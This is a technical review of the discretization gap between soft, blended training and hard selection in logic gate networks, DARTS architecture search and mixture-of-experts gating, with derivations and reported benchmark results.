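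The random starting point is a likely explanation. A nearly even blend of all 16 gates outputs about 0.5 whatever its inputs, because half of the gates output 1 for any input pair. Petersen and colleagues found that at the start of training each such blend shrinks the gradient to 10–20% of its previous size. After ten layers, at most a ten-millionth of it is left, so the early layers receive little training signal. For their convolutional networks, they introduced residual initialization, which starts each blend with about 90% of the weight on the gate that passes on its first input. This lets information and gradients pass through the whole network from the start. Without it, the accuracy of one of their large CIFAR-10 networks fell from 84.99% to 76.18%.

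Showing that the gap grows with depth requires comparing soft and hard accuracy at each depth, because accuracy can also fall when deeper networks perform poorly in both forms. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) compares two ways of wiring the layers. Randomly wired networks lost accuracy as they grew deeper, even with the best combination of starting point and training rule, while networks whose deeper layers keep access to the original inputs generally improved. The tested training rules included a straight-through estimator, which leaves no selection gap.

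### The sixteen weights as a cause

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* traces large gaps to using a separate weight for each gate. For any blend of the 16 formulas, the outputs for the four binary input pairs determine the output for every other input. The 16 weights therefore describe a function that needs only four numbers, so different sets of weights can describe the same function.

Neurons with identical outputs in the soft network can become different gates under hard selection. The neuron from the earlier example, with weights of 0.4 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.3 on OR, outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 for the four pairs. A neuron with weights of 0.6 on OR, 0.3 on AND and 0.1 on A gives the same outputs, so neither the soft network's loss nor its accuracy can distinguish between them. But hard selection turns the first into A and the second into OR.

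The proposed alternative stores the four numbers directly and rounds each to 0 or 1 at the end, which always produces the gate closest to the blend. Tests on CIFAR-100 used convolutional networks up to five times the usual depth. At the usual depth, the two versions had almost the same hard accuracy. At five times the depth, the four-number version's hard accuracy was more than 1.3 times that of the 16-weight version. Their soft accuracies differed by only a few per cent, so most of the difference arose in the switch.

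Poor rounding may not fully explain the four-number version's advantage, because that version also trains faster. In a very deep randomly wired network, it needed 26,000 steps to pass the best accuracy that the 16-weight version reached in 222,000. Some of its advantage may come from its neurons having more time to settle. Rounding each neuron in a trained 16-weight network to its closest gate could separate the two effects. Some gap would remain even then, since an output of 0.6 still has to be rounded to 1.

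### Measuring commitment instead of accuracy

Researchers use several quantities as stand-ins for the gap, including entropy, the largest weight at each node, and the share of nodes whose largest weight exceeds some threshold, such as Kim's 0.9. These take little compute because they require only the logits and no test data. They show in which layers blending persists, but they are poor estimates of lost accuracy.

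In Yousefi and colleagues' deep network, half the neurons looked untrained, but the gap was only about 3 points. Kim's soft mixtures with added Gumbel noise left many gates uncommitted, yet their final gap was only 0.2 points. An undecided neuron does little harm if its leading gates agree on the inputs that occur, or if later layers hardly use its output. Conversely, in Gerlach's constructed network, switching to hard selection changes the result greatly even though every neuron is almost fully committed.

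Gerlach also compared entropy with the change in loss when a single neuron switches to its top-scoring gate, and found little relation between them. The first-order term, which predicts this change much better, is the average over the data of

δ · (g_{i*} − h)

where δ is the gradient of the loss at the neuron's output. This product takes into account how far the output moves and how much the rest of the network reacts, both of which entropy leaves out. It requires data and a backward pass, but training computes the gradient anyway.

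Measures of commitment also depend on settings unrelated to the hard network. Lowering τ raises the top weight without changing which gate wins. Under residual initialization, the favoured gate starts with a logit of 5 and the others with 0, which gives it a weight of 0.908, so every neuron would pass Kim's threshold before training begins. The two neurons in the previous example also have different entropies, 1.09 and 0.90, even though their outputs are identical.

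*Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) avoids this last problem by using a neuron's outputs instead of its weights. Its "hardening error" is the distance between the four soft outputs and the truth table of the nearest gate. For outputs of 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, the nearest gate is OR and the error is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. If hard selection picks A instead, the distance to the selected gate is 0.67, so the measure can understate the change. It also counts all four input pairs equally, even if one never occurs in the data.

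### What each field compares

In other settings, the components usually have their own weights or the choice depends on the input, so the soft-minus-hard comparison leaves out different things.

| Field | Soft version | Hard version | Weights | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gate networks | Blend of 16 continuous gates | Boolean gate with the highest logit | Unchanged | Whether other gates would give a better hard network; detail lost when inputs become binary |
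| Architecture search, directly after the search | Supernet (the network that contains every candidate operation) | Supernet with only the selected operations | Unchanged | How well the selected architecture works after retraining |
| Architecture search, after retraining | Supernet | Selected architecture | Retrained | How much of the difference comes from the switch and how much from the new training run |
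| Gated networks | Blend with weights computed from each input | Component with the highest logit for that input | Unchanged | Large changes on the few inputs with nearly tied logits, which an average over all inputs hides |
| Expert routing in language models | The model with more experts active than in training | The model with its usual top-k routing | Unchanged | Any mismatch in normal use, because the model never trained with the larger blend |

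## How large is the gap in architecture search?

In architecture search, hard selection can remove nearly all of a network's accuracy, but the selected architecture can still do well after training from scratch. Both results come from DARTS, the 2018 method by Liu and colleagues that this line of research grew out of. Because retraining replaces the damaged weights, much of the later research is about whether the operations with the highest logits are the right ones.

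### How DARTS works

DARTS designs a small cell and stacks copies of it to form a network. A cell contains seven feature maps, or sets of intermediate results. Two are inputs from the two preceding cells, four are intermediate maps, and the last is an output that joins the four intermediate maps. Each intermediate map has edges from both inputs and from every earlier intermediate map, which makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 edges. Each edge is a selection node with eight candidates. Four are convolutions, image filters with trainable weights. The other four have no weights: two kinds of pooling, a skip connection that passes its input unchanged, and a "zero" operation that stands for no connection. The network uses two kinds of cell, one of which reduces the image's resolution, so the search adjusts 2 · 14 · 8 = 224 logits.

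During the search, every edge outputs a soft mixture of its eight operations. One half of the training images serves to adjust the filter weights w, and the other half serves to adjust the logits α. The goal has two levels:

min_α L_val(w*(α), α), where w*(α) = argmin_w L_train(w, α)

Computing w*(α) exactly would mean training the supernet to the end for every change in the logits. DARTS alternates between two small steps instead:

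1. Move the logits down the gradient, with respect to α, of L_val(w − ξ∇_w L_train(w, α), α).
2. Move the filter weights down the gradient of L_train(w, α).

The expression in the first step estimates what the filter weights would be after one more training step of size ξ. Setting ξ to 0 skips this estimate and saves time, but the resulting CIFAR-10 classifier had a test error of 3.00% instead of 2.76%.

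Each intermediate map keeps two operations at the end, and these must come from different maps, so 8 of the 14 edges survive. Liu and colleagues leave the zero operation out of this selection. Raising its logit mostly scales down the signal, and later normalization layers undo the scaling, so the logit's value means little. They retrain a larger network than the supernet, with 20 cells instead of 8 and more channels in each. They also run the search four times, train each result briefly, and keep the best, so a single bad selection need not reach the final network.

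### From 87.87% to 10.34%

*Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* reports the largest drop. A DARTS supernet reached 87.87% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the selected operations were given a weight of 1 and the others were removed, with the filter weights unchanged, accuracy fell to 10.34%, about chance level for ten classes. The gap is 77.5 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the worst softly trained logic gate network in the previous section.

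The paper attributes the drop to the layer-by-layer build-up of errors described earlier. Normalization layers may make the drop worse, because they can rely on averages collected from the blended signals. *LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a fast search method, re-estimates these averages for every candidate network before scoring it.

The final network starts with new weights and takes only the list of selected operations from the search, so none of this damage carries over. Its accuracy is 97.24% (a test error of 2.76%), about 9 points higher than the supernet's, but that difference mostly reflects a larger network and longer training.

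Accuracy with inherited weights can also be useless for comparing architectures. The same paper pruned DARTS cells further, to between three and six edges.

| Edges kept | Accuracy with inherited weights | Test error after retraining | Weights in the retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 14 | 10.03% | 5.83% | 1.5 million |
| 4 of 14 | 9.87% | 4.79% | 1.9 million |
| 5 of 14 | 10.12% | 3.23% | 2.2 million |
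| 6 of 14 | 9.96% | 2.91% | 2.7 million |

With inherited weights, all four architectures performed at chance level. After retraining, the worst had twice the error of the best, though their difference in size may explain much of that gap.

A good final network is also weaker evidence for the search than it seems. *FX-DARTS* (Rao, Zhao et al., 2025) cites findings that architectures in the DARTS search space differ very little in accuracy, that randomly chosen ones are competitive, and that the training recipe largely determines the reported results. In such a space, even a poor selection rule can lead to an error near 3%.

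### Nearly equal weights

The supernet loses so much partly because its blends are still nearly uniform when the search ends. Chu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Fair DARTS*, ran DARTS four times on CIFAR-10. The largest weight on any edge was about 0.3, and the smallest was above 0.1. On one edge, the weights of the seven operations ranged from 0.112 to 0.176.

Hard selection on this edge picks the third operation and discards 82% of the weight. The chosen operation's logit leads the runner-up's by only ln(0.176/0.174) = 0.011. The squared distance from the soft weights to the hard ones, which appears in the curvature formula, is 0.80, compared with 0.86 for an even blend of seven operations, so 50 epochs of search would have moved this edge barely closer to a hard choice. In Kim's logic gate networks, by contrast, most gates ended with a top weight above 0.9.

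*DNAD* (2025), a search method that also learns from an already trained network, attributes the even weights to every operation contributing something to the supernet's accuracy, so that training keeps all the weights moderate. The method therefore removes an operation only when its weight has become negligible, for instance below 0.01. Near-ties have also persisted despite some attempts to stabilize DARTS. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) reports them in Beta-DARTS, a later variant, which kept switching between a few candidates on a task of sharpening low-resolution images.

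A near-tie does little harm if the tied operations are about equally useful, because retraining would give similar networks whichever one was selected. DARTS's consistent bias toward the wrong operation is more serious.

### Why skip connections win

Skip connections tend to become dominant as the search goes on. In the runs by Chu and colleagues, they became clearly more common after about 20 epochs, and in the most extreme case they filled five of the eight places in a cell. The researchers also searched directly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a network of 19 searchable layers. The search selected skip connections for 11 of the layers, which amounts to deleting them, and the resulting network reached only 66.4% accuracy.

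Chu and colleagues attribute this to how a skip connection works in a blend. Adding a layer's input to the output of a convolution makes deep networks easier to train, an effect known from ResNet, a widely used image network. The skip connection's weight therefore rises quickly, and the softmax lowers the convolutions' weights. But the benefit comes from combining the two, and hard selection keeps the skip connection while discarding the convolution. Their method, Fair DARTS, gives each operation an independent weight between 0 and 1, so one can rise without lowering the rest. On ImageNet, it removed one layer instead of 11, and accuracy rose to 75.6%.

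Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, show that a large weight on the skip connection can even be the best choice for the blend. They assume that all the edges in a cell estimate the same ideal feature map m*. On a given edge, the skip connection offers the input x as an estimate, and a convolution offers its output o. If the two estimates have uncorrelated errors, the blend with the lowest error variance has the weights

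w_skip = Var(o − m*) / (Var(o − m*) + Var(x − m*)) and w_conv = 1 − w_skip

Suppose the error variance is 1 for the skip connection and 3 for the convolution. The best weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the blend's error variance is 0.75² · 1 + 0.25² · 3 = 0.75, which is lower than that of either operation alone.

The skip connection usually has the smaller error because x already blends earlier results, while o comes from a single convolution. But x is accurate only because of convolutions elsewhere in the cell. If the skip connection is selected on every edge, no convolutions remain to produce an accurate x. The theory also implies that the bias grows as the supernet improves, and Wang and colleagues found that the skip connections' lead increased with the supernet's validation accuracy.

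The assumption of a shared target was tested by swapping two edges in every cell of a trained DARTS supernet, which lowered accuracy from 88.44% to 81.09%. Swapping layers in VGG, an image network without skip connections, lowered accuracy from 92.69% to 9.83%. The edges of a DARTS cell are thus fairly interchangeable, as the theory requires.

### Curvature as a warning sign

Zela and colleagues studied these failures in four reduced versions of the DARTS search space. S1 offers two preselected operations per edge. S2 offers a convolution and a skip connection, and S3 adds the zero operation. S4 offers a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. On S4, DARTS selected the noise operation for five of the eight places in a cell.

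Researchers trained all 81 architectures in a still smaller search space, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best architecture but moved away from it after about 40 epochs. This could not be detected from the supernet's validation error, which did not get worse. The researchers conclude that the logits were overfitting to the validation images.

To establish the link described earlier between low curvature and small drops, they compared each supernet's discretization gap on the validation set with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the logits. This eigenvalue is the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most.

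The eigenvalue also correlated with the error after retraining, at 0.867 across 24 architectures from S1. The curvature account does not directly explain this correlation, because it concerns inherited weights, which retraining discards. High curvature may instead be a sign that the search has begun to overfit.

The eigenvalue is a useful symptom in either case. Zela and colleagues smooth it over neighbouring epochs, stop the search once it has grown by more than a third in five epochs, and return the architecture from five epochs earlier. This lowered the average test error in all 12 combinations of the four spaces and three datasets. The largest improvement, from 9.88% to 2.80%, was on S1 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

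Stronger regularization during the search had similar effects. The researchers increased the penalty on large filter weights to up to 81 times its usual value, or hid parts of the images and feature maps. Curvature stayed lower, hard selection reduced accuracy less, and the retrained networks generally had lower errors.

One of their experiments, on estimating the shift between the two images of a stereo pair, shows how far the errors of the soft and hard networks can diverge. The strongest image distortions during the search raised the supernet's validation error from 4.49 to 7.45, while the retrained network's test error fell from 3.83 to 2.33. The selected network was also larger, with 12.25 million weights instead of 9.65 million, which may account for some of the gain.

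DARTS's designers had tuned it for the original search space with CIFAR-10, and regularization made no clear difference there (2.95% error compared with 2.91%). When only the dataset was changed, to CIFAR-100, regularization lowered the error from 20.58% to 18.01%.

Chen and Hsieh try to flatten the loss directly. Their method, SmoothDARTS, adds random numbers between −ε and ε to the selection weights before each update of the filter weights, so the filters have to work with a range of blends. To second order, the average loss under this noise is

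L(w, A) + (ε²/6) · Tr(H)

where A stands for the selection weights and Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Training on noisy weights therefore also penalizes curvature. A stricter version searches for the most harmful change within the same limit, which doubles the search time from 8 to 16 hours in their benchmark runs. On CIFAR-10, the random version lowered the test error from 3.00% to 2.67%, and the stricter one lowered it to 2.61%. On S1, the share of operations without trainable weights fell from 100% to 12.5%.

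Their measurements also suggest that curvature is not the whole explanation. GDAS, which draws single operations during the search, had the fastest-growing curvature of the methods they compared, yet its architectures did not get worse over time.

### Choosing by the accuracy lost on removal

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the selection rule. They define an operation's strength as the supernet's accuracy after they keep only that operation on its edge and retrain the rest of the network. On S2, the skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of the 14 edges, but by this measure the convolution was the better choice on half of them.

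Retraining the supernet for every candidate is expensive, so their method uses a cheaper test:

1. Pick an edge at random.
2. Remove one operation at a time, leaving the others in place, and record the validation accuracy.
3. Select the operation whose removal lowers accuracy most, and delete the others on that edge.
4. Train the supernet for a few more epochs, then move to the next edge.

Once every edge has its operation, a similar test decides which two edges to keep for each intermediate map.

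With this rule, the average test error of DARTS on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.00% to 2.61%, and that of the random version of SmoothDARTS fell from 2.67% to 2.54%. The search took 0.8 GPU days instead of 0.4. When DARTS kept the extra training between choices but selected the operation with the largest weight, its error was 2.85%, so about 0.15 percentage points of its improvement came from the training and 0.24 from the new rule.

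The reduced search spaces allow a comparison of all these remedies. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 after retraining, in per cent.

| Method | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.84 | 4.85 | 3.34 | 7.20 | Zela and colleagues |
| DARTS with early stopping | 3.01 | 3.26 | 2.74 | 3.71 | Zela and colleagues |
| DARTS with a stronger weight penalty | 2.78 | 3.31 | 2.51 | 3.56 | Zela and colleagues |
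| SmoothDARTS, stricter version | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.49 | 2.87 | Chen and Hsieh |
| DARTS with the removal test | 3.50 | 2.79 | 2.49 | 2.64 | Wang and colleagues |
| Removal test, all weights equal | 2.86 | 2.59 | 2.52 | 2.58 | Wang and colleagues |

On S4, early stopping halves the damage, while the removal test nearly eliminates it. An operation that outputs noise can hold a large weight, but removing it does not hurt the supernet.

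The most surprising result is in the last row, where Wang and colleagues never trained the logits, so all operations in a blend kept equal weights. The removal test still found architectures as good as those from a normal DARTS search, or better. In the full DARTS space, its error was somewhat higher than with trained logits, at 2.87% instead of 2.61%. A supernet can therefore be used to choose a good architecture even when its blends are as far from hard selection as possible.

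NAS-Bench-201 is a benchmark that lists the accuracy of 15,625 architectures. DARTS had a test error of 45.7% on it, the removal test lowered this to 11.89%, and equal weights lowered it to 6.20%. Random search averages 6.30% on the same benchmark, according to a table compiled by Gandhi and colleagues. The removal test therefore greatly reduces DARTS's error, but on this benchmark it does not clearly beat random search.

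### What newer work reports

The gap remains a concern as the method spreads to language models. For each layer of a language model, *DASH* (2026) selects one type of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to each other. It lowers the temperature during the search to reduce what it calls a "soft-to-hard mismatch". After the argmax, the selected model is trained to imitate the original one so that its weights can adapt.

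*PEML* (2026), a method for adapting one model to several tasks, bounds the gap. If the largest weight is at least 1 − ε, hard selection changes the objective by at most 2Lε, where L limits how fast the objective can change with the selection weights. For the Fair DARTS edge with a top weight of 0.176, ε is 0.824 and the bound is 1.65L. The bound can never exceed 2L, so it is almost uninformative for weights this even.

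The same paper reports a gap of only 0.7 percentage points for a softmax followed by argmax, and 1.1 points for the straight-through estimator. The second figure cannot be a selection gap in the sense used here, because a straight-through network already makes a hard selection in its forward pass. Both figures probably include other differences between the compared models.

In their paper on *confopt*, a software library for such searches, Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025) question how researchers rank the remedies, arguing that results on the DARTS benchmark have saturated and that many reported improvements are within the margin of noise. They built nine variants of the benchmark in which the supernet and the final network have the same size, and trained every selected architecture with nine settings.

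The ranking of seven search methods changed considerably between variants. In a variant with a single large cell, the DARTS architecture reached at best 78.35% accuracy, the lowest of the seven, while the best method reached 89.54%. In a deep variant with extra skip connections around the convolutions, DARTS came second with 88.34% and SmoothDARTS came last with 81.72%. Each method was represented by one selected architecture, so chance plays a part. Even so, the results make it hard to call any remedy best in general.

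Gandhi and colleagues avoid the blend by training their supernet on single operations. Each candidate architecture is a hard network from the start. Before scoring a candidate, they give the shared weights six quick updates. On NAS-Bench-201, the search took about seven minutes and found architectures with an average test error of 6.81%. In the larger DARTS space, it took about 44 minutes, and the retrained networks had an error of 3.05%.

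Candidates that are never blended can still be hard to rank when they inherit shared weights. The best architecture the search found was almost equally good with and without the six updates, at 90.73% and 90.68% validation accuracy. But without the updates, the architecture it finally returned was 1.28 points worse than the best one it had seen, and with them it was 0.75 points worse.

The preference for skip connections also persisted. In early runs, the rankings favoured architectures with many skip connections and zero operations, so Gandhi and colleagues moved half of each skip connection's probability, and 55% of each zero operation's, to the other candidates before choosing. Blending therefore cannot be the only cause of this bias. Operations without weights need no training, which gives them an advantage in any comparison made before the convolutions are well trained.

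## What changes when a gate chooses anew for each input?

Architecture search usually retrains the selected operations, but the experts in a gated network normally keep the weights they learned during soft training. At deployment, a selected expert must therefore produce a good output on its own. Whether it can depends largely on the training loss.

### The two losses of 1991

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), compared two ways to train a gate together with its experts. For one input, let t be the target, g_i the output of expert i, w_i the weight the gate gives that expert, and h = Σ_i w_i g_i the blend. The blend loss is the squared error of the combined output:

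(t − h)²

The single-expert loss is the weighted average of the experts' own squared errors:

Σ_i w_i (t − g_i)²

This is the error to expect if the gate draws one expert at random, with probabilities w_i, and uses only that expert's output.

To see how the two are related, write t − g_i as (t − h) + (h − g_i). Squaring this, multiplying by w_i and summing over the experts gives

Σ_i w_i (t − g_i)² = (t − h)² + 2(t − h) Σ_i w_i (h − g_i) + Σ_i w_i (g_i − h)²

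The middle term is zero, because the weights sum to 1 and the weighted outputs sum to h. That leaves

Σ_i w_i (t − g_i)² = (t − h)² + Σ_i w_i (g_i − h)²

This rearranges the earlier formula for the advantage of hedging. The last term is the spread of the experts around their blend, which the blend loss does not directly penalize.

Suppose the target is 1 and two experts, each with a weight of 0.5, output 0 and 2. The blend is exactly 1, so the blend loss is 0. Hard selection would miss by 1 whichever expert the gate picked, so the single-expert loss is 1, all of it from the spread between the two outputs.

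Gradient descent on the blend loss does not change these experts. The gradient for expert i's output is −2w_i(t − h), so all experts receive the same error, t − h, scaled by their weights, and here that error is zero. Gradient descent can even push an expert away from the target. If the second expert's output rises from 2 to 3, the blend becomes 1.5, and gradient descent lowers the first expert's output, which is already too low at 0. Jacobs and colleagues explain that each expert has to cancel the error left over by all the others, which leads to solutions that use many experts for each input.

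With the single-expert loss, the gradient is −2w_i(t − g_i), which contains only the expert's own error. The expert at 0 moves up towards 1 and the expert at 2 moves down towards 1, wherever the other one is. Changing one expert can still alter the gate's weights, but it cannot reverse the direction another expert has to move.

The blend loss also doesn't limit how far the experts drift apart. Outputs of 1 − c and 1 + c give a perfect blend for any c, while the error of each expert alone grows as c². Joint training can do harm even when the model keeps its blend at test time, as ensembles do when they combine the outputs of several networks. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) reports that networks trained jointly on their combined output generally do worse than networks trained independently. The paper attributes this to similar networks being made to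 appear more diverse than they are.

The single-expert loss also removes the incentive to spread weight across experts. It is a weighted average of the experts' errors, so no split can give a lower loss than putting all the weight on the best expert. Gradient descent raises the weight of any expert whose error is below the current weighted average and lowers the weight of any whose error is above it. Jacobs and colleagues found that the system tends to devote a single expert to each training case.

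For their experiments they chose a third loss, which performed better:

−log Σ_i w_i exp(−½ (t − g_i)²)

The advantage of the logarithmic loss is how it divides learning among the experts. If two equally weighted experts miss the target by 2 and 3, their gradients under the single-expert loss have sizes 2 and 3, so the worse expert changes faster. Under the logarithmic loss, the sizes are 1.85 and 0.23, so the better expert changes faster and quickly becomes a specialist for that input.

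The logarithmic loss can still favor split weights when identical inputs have different targets. If the target is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and the experts output 0 and 2, equal weights give an average loss of 0.57, while putting all the weight on one expert gives 1. Hard selection would then always give the same one of those two answers for that input.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the logarithmic loss on recordings of 75 speakers, where the task was to distinguish four vowels using two acoustic measurements. They used four or eight experts, each able to draw only one straight boundary. In every run, the gate ended up giving practically zero weight to all but two or three experts, whatever the input. The mixtures and ordinary networks of similar size both classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures needed about half as many passes through the training data.

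The mixture was trained with a loss that scored each expert's output separately, which prepared it for hard selection, but in this test it answered with the weighted average of all the experts. By the identity, switching from single experts to a blend never raises the average squared error, but the reverse switch can.

### Soft and hard gates differ only near ties

The training loss determines how well each expert works alone. The harm from switching to hard selection also depends on how often the gate gives several experts similar weights. Rastegar analyses this dependence for a model with one layer of experts and squared error.

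Let m(x) be the gap between the highest and second-highest logits for input x. With two experts, the soft gate gives the lower-scoring expert a weight of 1/(1 + e^{m(x)/τ}). At τ = 0.05, that weight is 0.27 for a gap of 0.05, 0.12 for a gap of 0.1, and 0.018 for a gap of 0.2. For a gap of 1, it is about two billionths, and soft and hard gates give practically the same output. The difference between them over a whole dataset therefore depends on the probability that an input falls within roughly τ of a tie, which Rastegar calls the boundary mass.

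The main theorem makes two assumptions:

- Near-ties are rare. For some constants C and α > 0, the probability that m(x) is at most s is no more than C·s^α, for every s > 0 and every router under consideration.
- Targets never exceed B_Y in size, and expert outputs never exceed B_f.

Let L_soft and L_hard be the average squared errors of the two versions, with the same experts and the same router. For any τ between 0 and 1, the proof gives

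|L_soft − L_hard| ≤ 4B_f (B_Y + B_f)(K − 1) C Γ(α + 1) τ^α

where Γ is the gamma function, with Γ(2) = 1.

The two squared errors on an input differ by at most 2(B_Y + B_f) times the difference between the two outputs. The earlier bounds limit the difference in outputs to 2B_f times the total weight of the losing experts, and that weight to (K − 1)e^{−m/τ}. The average of e^{−m/τ} over the inputs is at most CΓ(α + 1)τ^α, because only inputs near a tie contribute much.

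If α = 1, halving the temperature halves the bound. Rastegar shows that α = 1 for a fixed router under fairly mild conditions: the boundary between any two experts must be smooth, the logits must separate at a nonzero rate on either side, and the data must not concentrate near the boundary. For two experts whose logit difference follows a standard normal distribution, the probability that one leads the other by less than 0.1 is about 2 · 0.1 · 0.399, or 8%.

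Rastegar checked the prediction on artificial data of this kind, with two linear experts. The hard model was exactly right by construction, so the whole gap is error that the soft gate added.

| τ | Inputs within 2τ of a tie | Soft error minus hard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.2% | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 8.0% | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 31.2% | 0.120 |
| 0.6 | 77.0% | 0.339 |

The experiment doesn't satisfy the theorem's second assumption, because linear experts with normally distributed inputs have unbounded outputs. The gap still grows almost in proportion to τ. In this case, switching to hard selection improves the model. The theorem limits only the size of the difference, so hard selection can make a model better or worse.

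The gap also depends on where the boundary lies, not only on temperature. In another experiment, Rastegar held τ at 0.1 and moved the boundary from the middle of the data to 2.25 standard deviations away, where inputs are scarce. The share of inputs near a tie fell from 15.9% to 1.3%, and the gap fell from 0.061 to 0.005. A small fixed disturbance of the router changed the selected expert for 2.5% of inputs before the move and 0.2% after it.

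A router can also offset a higher temperature by learning larger logits, since only the ratio of lead to temperature matters. When Rastegar trained a router with fixed experts, raising τ from 0.05 to 0.4 made its learned weights 2.7 times as large. The temperature rose eightfold, while the boundary mass rose about threefold, from 0.056 to 0.163.

The theorem assumes that near-ties are rare for every router under consideration, which is its weak point in practice. This assumption excludes a router that gives all experts equal logits, since every input is then a tie, yet routers often start training close to that state. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will move them away from it. For example, if the target is always 1 and the experts output 0 and 2, the blend loss is lowest when every input is an exact tie. Rastegar separates the two questions in the same way and leaves open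 which partitions of the inputs realistic routers and experts would learn.

Rastegar also proves that the best soft models approach a best hard model as τ goes to 0, under the theorem's assumptions and a further condition that keeps the parameters within a compact set. The result applies to models with the lowest possible loss at each temperature, which gradient descent may not find.

### How hard trained gates become

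Some trained gates produce few near-ties. In *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026) trained small models with four experts to imitate a fixed transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One version used top-p routing, which runs the smallest set of experts whose weights add up to at least p, here 0.7. A gate with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 would run two experts, and a gate with a top weight of 0.75 would run one.

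After training on 800,000 examples, the two configurations that Ghosh and colleagues discuss in detail averaged 1.03 and 1.07 experts per input. The highest average in their results was 1.12. Since every input needs at least one expert, an average of 1.03 means at most 3% of inputs used more than one.

A single active expert only guarantees a top weight of 0.7, so the others could still hold up to 30%. The entropy of the weights rules this out for most inputs. It averaged at most 0.166 across the configurations, compared with 1.386 for an even split among four experts and 0.611 for a 0.7/0.3 split.

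The gates also became harder with more data. In one configuration, the average fell from 1.21 after training on 8,000 examples to a final value of 1.03, and in another it fell from 1.37 to 1.07. Ghosh and colleagues do not attribute the decline to a specific cause, and each figure comes from a single run.

These models dropped the low-weight experts during training, so they did not learn with a full soft mixture. The counts show that a gate can become nearly hard without any penalty on undecided weights, but they do not measure a discretization gap. The task was also artificial, and the models had a single layer of experts.

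### Networks trained with soft gates and run with hard ones

Deep networks with many gates can do much worse. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *SkipNet*, added gates to ResNets, whose layers are grouped into blocks. For every image, a small gating network in front of each block decides whether to run the block or skip it. If x is the block's input, F(x) its output and G the gate's value, the next block receives

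G · F(x) + (1 − G) · x

With soft gates, G is a probability during training but is rounded to 0 or 1 at inference to save computation. If x = 1, F(x) = 2 and G = 0.6, the next block receives 1.6 in training but 2 after rounding. If G = 0.4, it receives 1.4 in training but 1 after rounding. A 38-layer network has 18 such blocks, so these shifts can build up.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a version trained with a straight-through estimator, so that its gates were hard in every forward pass. They adjusted the hard-trained networks to use about as much computation as the soft-trained ones. The table shows test accuracy and includes ordinary networks without gates for reference.

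| Data | Layers | Gates hard in training | Gates soft in training | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38 | 90.83% | 66.67% | 92.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 67.68% | 21.70% | 68.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74 | 67.79% | 25.47% | 70.64% |

The soft-trained networks are 24 to 46 percentage points worse. Both gated versions use hard gates at inference, so the table compares two training methods. Wang and colleagues do not report the soft-trained networks' accuracy before rounding, so the discretization gap cannot be calculated. They suggest that the mismatch between training and inference may explain the lower accuracy. This is plausible, because a ResNet with soft gates is still an ordinary differentiable network that should learn these tasks reasonably well, but some of the deficit could come from poorer training.

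The full SkipNet method first trains with hard gates, then uses reinforcement learning to refine the gates so that they skip more blocks. The 110-layer networks needed 50% less computation on CIFAR-10 and 37% less on CIFAR-100, with accuracy within half a percentage point of the full network. Reinforcement learning alone, starting from random weights, reached only about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level.

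Even when researchers report the accuracy with soft gates, it can be a poor guide to what the gates have learned. In *Switchable Activation Networks*, Ale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give every unit its own on-off gate and warn that soft evaluation can show nearly perfect accuracy even when very few gates are above the threshold for staying on. As with the zero operation in DARTS, normalization layers often undo a soft gate's scaling. If a gate of 0.1 shrinks a unit's outputs for two images from 4 and 8 to 0.4 and 0.8, normalization turns either pair into −1 and 1. Hard selection with a threshold of 0.5 switches the unit off, and the difference between the images disappears.

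The switch also makes the stored averages in these layers outdated, which Ale and colleagues say can severely reduce accuracy. They recompute the averages after the switch, as Gandhi and colleagues do in architecture search. Recomputing them corrects the scaling but cannot restore information from a unit that is off.

Designers can instead try to close the gap during training by penalizing undecided gates. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) did this with an autoencoder, a network that here compresses hand-drawn sketches to 32 numbers and then reconstructs them, with several decoders as its experts. During training, the reconstruction is a softmax-weighted blend of all the decoders' outputs, but at inference only the decoder with the highest logit runs.

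Training compares the blended reconstruction with the original sketch. This is the blend loss of 1991, which can produce decoders that work only in combination. Two penalties counteract this. The first is the entropy of the weights for each sketch. The gate could minimise it by sending every sketch to the same decoder, so the second penalty pushes the average use of the decoders towards equality. With two decoders, an even blend for every sketch minimises the second penalty but has an entropy of 0.69. Sending half the sketches entirely to each decoder minimises both. Jacobs and colleagues had also considered penalties that favour a single active expert, but thought it simpler to change the loss.

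Nikolic and colleagues report no comparison of soft and hard reconstruction on the same weights, so their results cannot show how much of the gap the entropy penalty removed. They do compare two ways of assigning sketches to decoders. Test error was about 15.7 with a learned gate and seven decoders, and 16.6 when the sketches' human category labels determined the choice among five decoders. The balance penalty worked only partly, since roughly half of the decoders remained inactive.

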